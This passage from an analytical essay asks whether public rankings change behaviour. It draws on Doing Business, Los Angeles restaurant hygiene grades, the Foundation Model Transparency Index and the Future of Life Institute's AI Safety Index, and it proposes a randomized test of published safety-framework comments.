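A bad rank discouraged investors, but a good rank barely helped. The penalty for ranking 130th shrank to 0.6 points and was only weakly significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between respondents, such as experience. Real investors also have much more information than the respondents were given. Still, the results suggest that governments had good reason to worry about a poor rank.

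It is less clear that businesses benefited from the reforms. Doshi and colleagues cite a study that compared the ranking, which was based on formal rules, with surveys of firms. It found that the rules had little to do with firms' experience, and that some firms in low-ranking countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranking ones. AI companies could similarly respond to a score by improving their published policies more than their practices.

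### Did restaurant grades prevent food poisoning?

Restaurant hygiene grades once seemed to show that publishing a score could reduce harm. Los Angeles County introduced them in January 1998. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, customers had responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California.

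*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions have adopted restaurant grades since that finding. In 61% of the local debates the researchers identified, officials or commentators cited the fall in illness as a reason to introduce grades.

Jin and Leslie assume that, without grades, admissions in Los Angeles would have followed the same path as elsewhere in California. Their data covered 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues obtained data for 1983 to 2009 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began in 1998. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked around 1994 and were already falling by the time grading started.

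An outbreak can make a useless policy look effective. Suppose two counties each normally have 100 hospital admissions for foodborne illness a year, and an outbreak raises the number in one county to 150. If that county introduces restaurant hygiene grades just before the outbreak ends, its admissions will fall by a third while the other county's stay the same, even if no restaurant has become cleaner.

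To check for this, Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading policies, and found almost the same "effect" there. They also corrected the statistical model, which had assumed that food-borne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Using the corrected model, with Southern California as the comparison, they found no effect of grading.

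In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their original conclusion that admissions fell relative to the rest of California. But they found the fall was clear only when compared with central and northern California, and was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. Unless the grades also improved restaurants outside Los Angeles, the Southern California comparison seems more informative, because those counties had the same outbreak.

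The grades may still have prevented some illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader explain in a working-paper version of their study that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions. Methods that avoid mistaking these outbreaks for an effect of grading are too weak to detect even substantial benefits. The researchers also didn't re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, so the grades may well have led restaurants to improve.

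*Digitizing Disclosure* provides further evidence that restaurants respond to public scores. It describes a collaboration with the review site Yelp to display hygiene scores in San Francisco. Signs that customers intended to buy fell by 12% at low-scoring restaurants compared with others. A prominent alert about poor hygiene reduced them by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert. Customers saw these scores while choosing where to eat and could easily go elsewhere. A large business that has built its products on one company's AI model may find it much harder to switch.

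### What moved the transparency index?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides the strongest evidence that a score has changed what AI companies do, although its averages don't reliably measure how large the change was.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Who compiled the evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies | Same 100 |
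| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies; researchers for the other six | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |

In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to write transparency reports for the index. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Wan and colleagues attribute much of that year's 21-point rise to these disclosures. Since the companies wrote the reports at the index team's request, the index almost certainly prompted some of the disclosures. Not all of them were revealing. For instance, several companies gained credit by clarifying that they didn't use human labour to create training data.

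The average then fell by 17 points, but much of the fall came from changes in which companies the index covered, not from changes in companies' behaviour. Wan and colleagues give the changes for eight of the nine companies in both editions, and those eight fell by an average of about 6 points. (The ninth, AI21 Labs, also fell slightly.) Most of the remaining 11 points came from the change in coverage. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged just over 21.

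Even the 6-point drop is partly due to a change in who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. Among the other six companies with published changes, the average fell by less than a point. Gains of 31 points at IBM and 16 at Writer almost offset losses of 29 at Meta and 14 at OpenAI, along with smaller losses at Amazon and Google.

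The indicators also became stricter, so an unchanged score could mean that a company had disclosed more. Comparing only the nine unchanged indicators would avoid this problem, but nine are too few to represent the whole index. We therefore can't tell from the averages whether the typical company became more secretive, although some companies clearly stopped disclosing information they had previously published.

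In 2025, companies still clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures after seeing their draft scores. They did so on about 19 indicators each, which raised their final scores by an average of almost 10 points. Wan and colleagues also credit the index with prompting some companies to explain how they protect their models from theft. But only 7 of the 23 companies they contacted agreed to write a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before, and one that declined said its team was too busy.

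### Has the AI Safety Index changed anything?

The record of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is more mixed. By July 2026, five of the nine companies it graded had published safety frameworks. Two of them, Meta and xAI, released their first versions in February 2025, about two months after receiving poor grades in the index's first edition. Both had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a framework by then, so the releases may not have been a response to the index, despite the timing. The institute itself notes that the more recent updates came as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

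Companies have become more willing to answer the institute's survey. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that there was little or no interest at first, whereas five of the nine companies answered in 2026. But xAI didn't answer that year, though it had answered every previous survey.

During the same period, the four highest-ranked companies weakened their pledges to pause development, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other criticisms have also had little visible effect. Few companies set measurable danger thresholds, a weakness that the institute says has persisted since earlier editions. No company had run human uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people cause harm, on the flagship models the index assessed.

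Real but weak reputational pressure would produce roughly this pattern. Answering a survey takes some staff time, while a company that pauses development could lose its lead over competitors.

Tegmark also told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". That may be true, but he runs the organisation that produces the index, and the article gives no example of a practice that changed because of it. Better evidence would be a company's statement that a low grade led it to make a particular change, with records showing that it hadn't already planned the change. Mistral publicly disputed the criteria, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers add their own safety controls to open models.

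### Testing whether a score causes improvement

A new law, pressure from customers or an earlier promise may be the reason a company's practices improve after a score comes out. An unusually bad year may also have lowered the first score, as the salmonella outbreak did for Los Angeles. Some recovery would then have been likely even if the score had not been published.

SaferAI could test whether publishing its comments improves companies' safety frameworks by randomizing which criteria it comments on publicly, since there are too few leading AI companies for a useful experiment that scores some and not others. It could score every framework on all 65 criteria, publish its comments on a randomly chosen half, and keep the rest private for a year. If scores then rose by 8 points on the criteria with published comments and 5 on the others, the comments would probably have caused about 3 points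 of the rise. That estimate would be too low if the published comments also led companies to improve on the other criteria. The experiment would only measure changes to the frameworks, so an auditor would need to check whether companies' practices had changed too.

### A race to improve, or a safe place in the middle?

Supporters of rankings hope that companies will compete to come first. *Doing Business* shows that at least some governments do compete, and IBM, which scored 95 on the transparency index, shows that an AI company can score far above the others. IBM disclosed information on six indicators where no other company did.

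The opposing view is that most companies only want to avoid embarrassment. Wan and colleagues suspect this of the large developers in the middle of their ranking. The experiment with investors is consistent with this view, since a bad rank hurt a country more than a good one helped it. A company that ranks first may also stop trying to improve. Anthropic can truthfully say it leads the AI Safety Index, although its overall grade is only a C+.

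Both views may be right about different companies. The three highest scorers on the transparency index sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers want detailed information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. IBM therefore has a commercial reason to lead the index, while a company that earns most of its money from the public may have little to gain beyond avoiding last place.

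Rankings also put no pressure on companies that all get worse together. If Larkfield and its competitors each lose 10 points for dropping the same commitment, their ranks stay the same. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. The institute's absolute grading standard is meant to avoid this problem. Yet between December 2025 and July 2026, while reviewers criticised the retreat from pause pledges, the scores of the top three companies fell by only 0.01 to 0.07 points, and Meta's rose.
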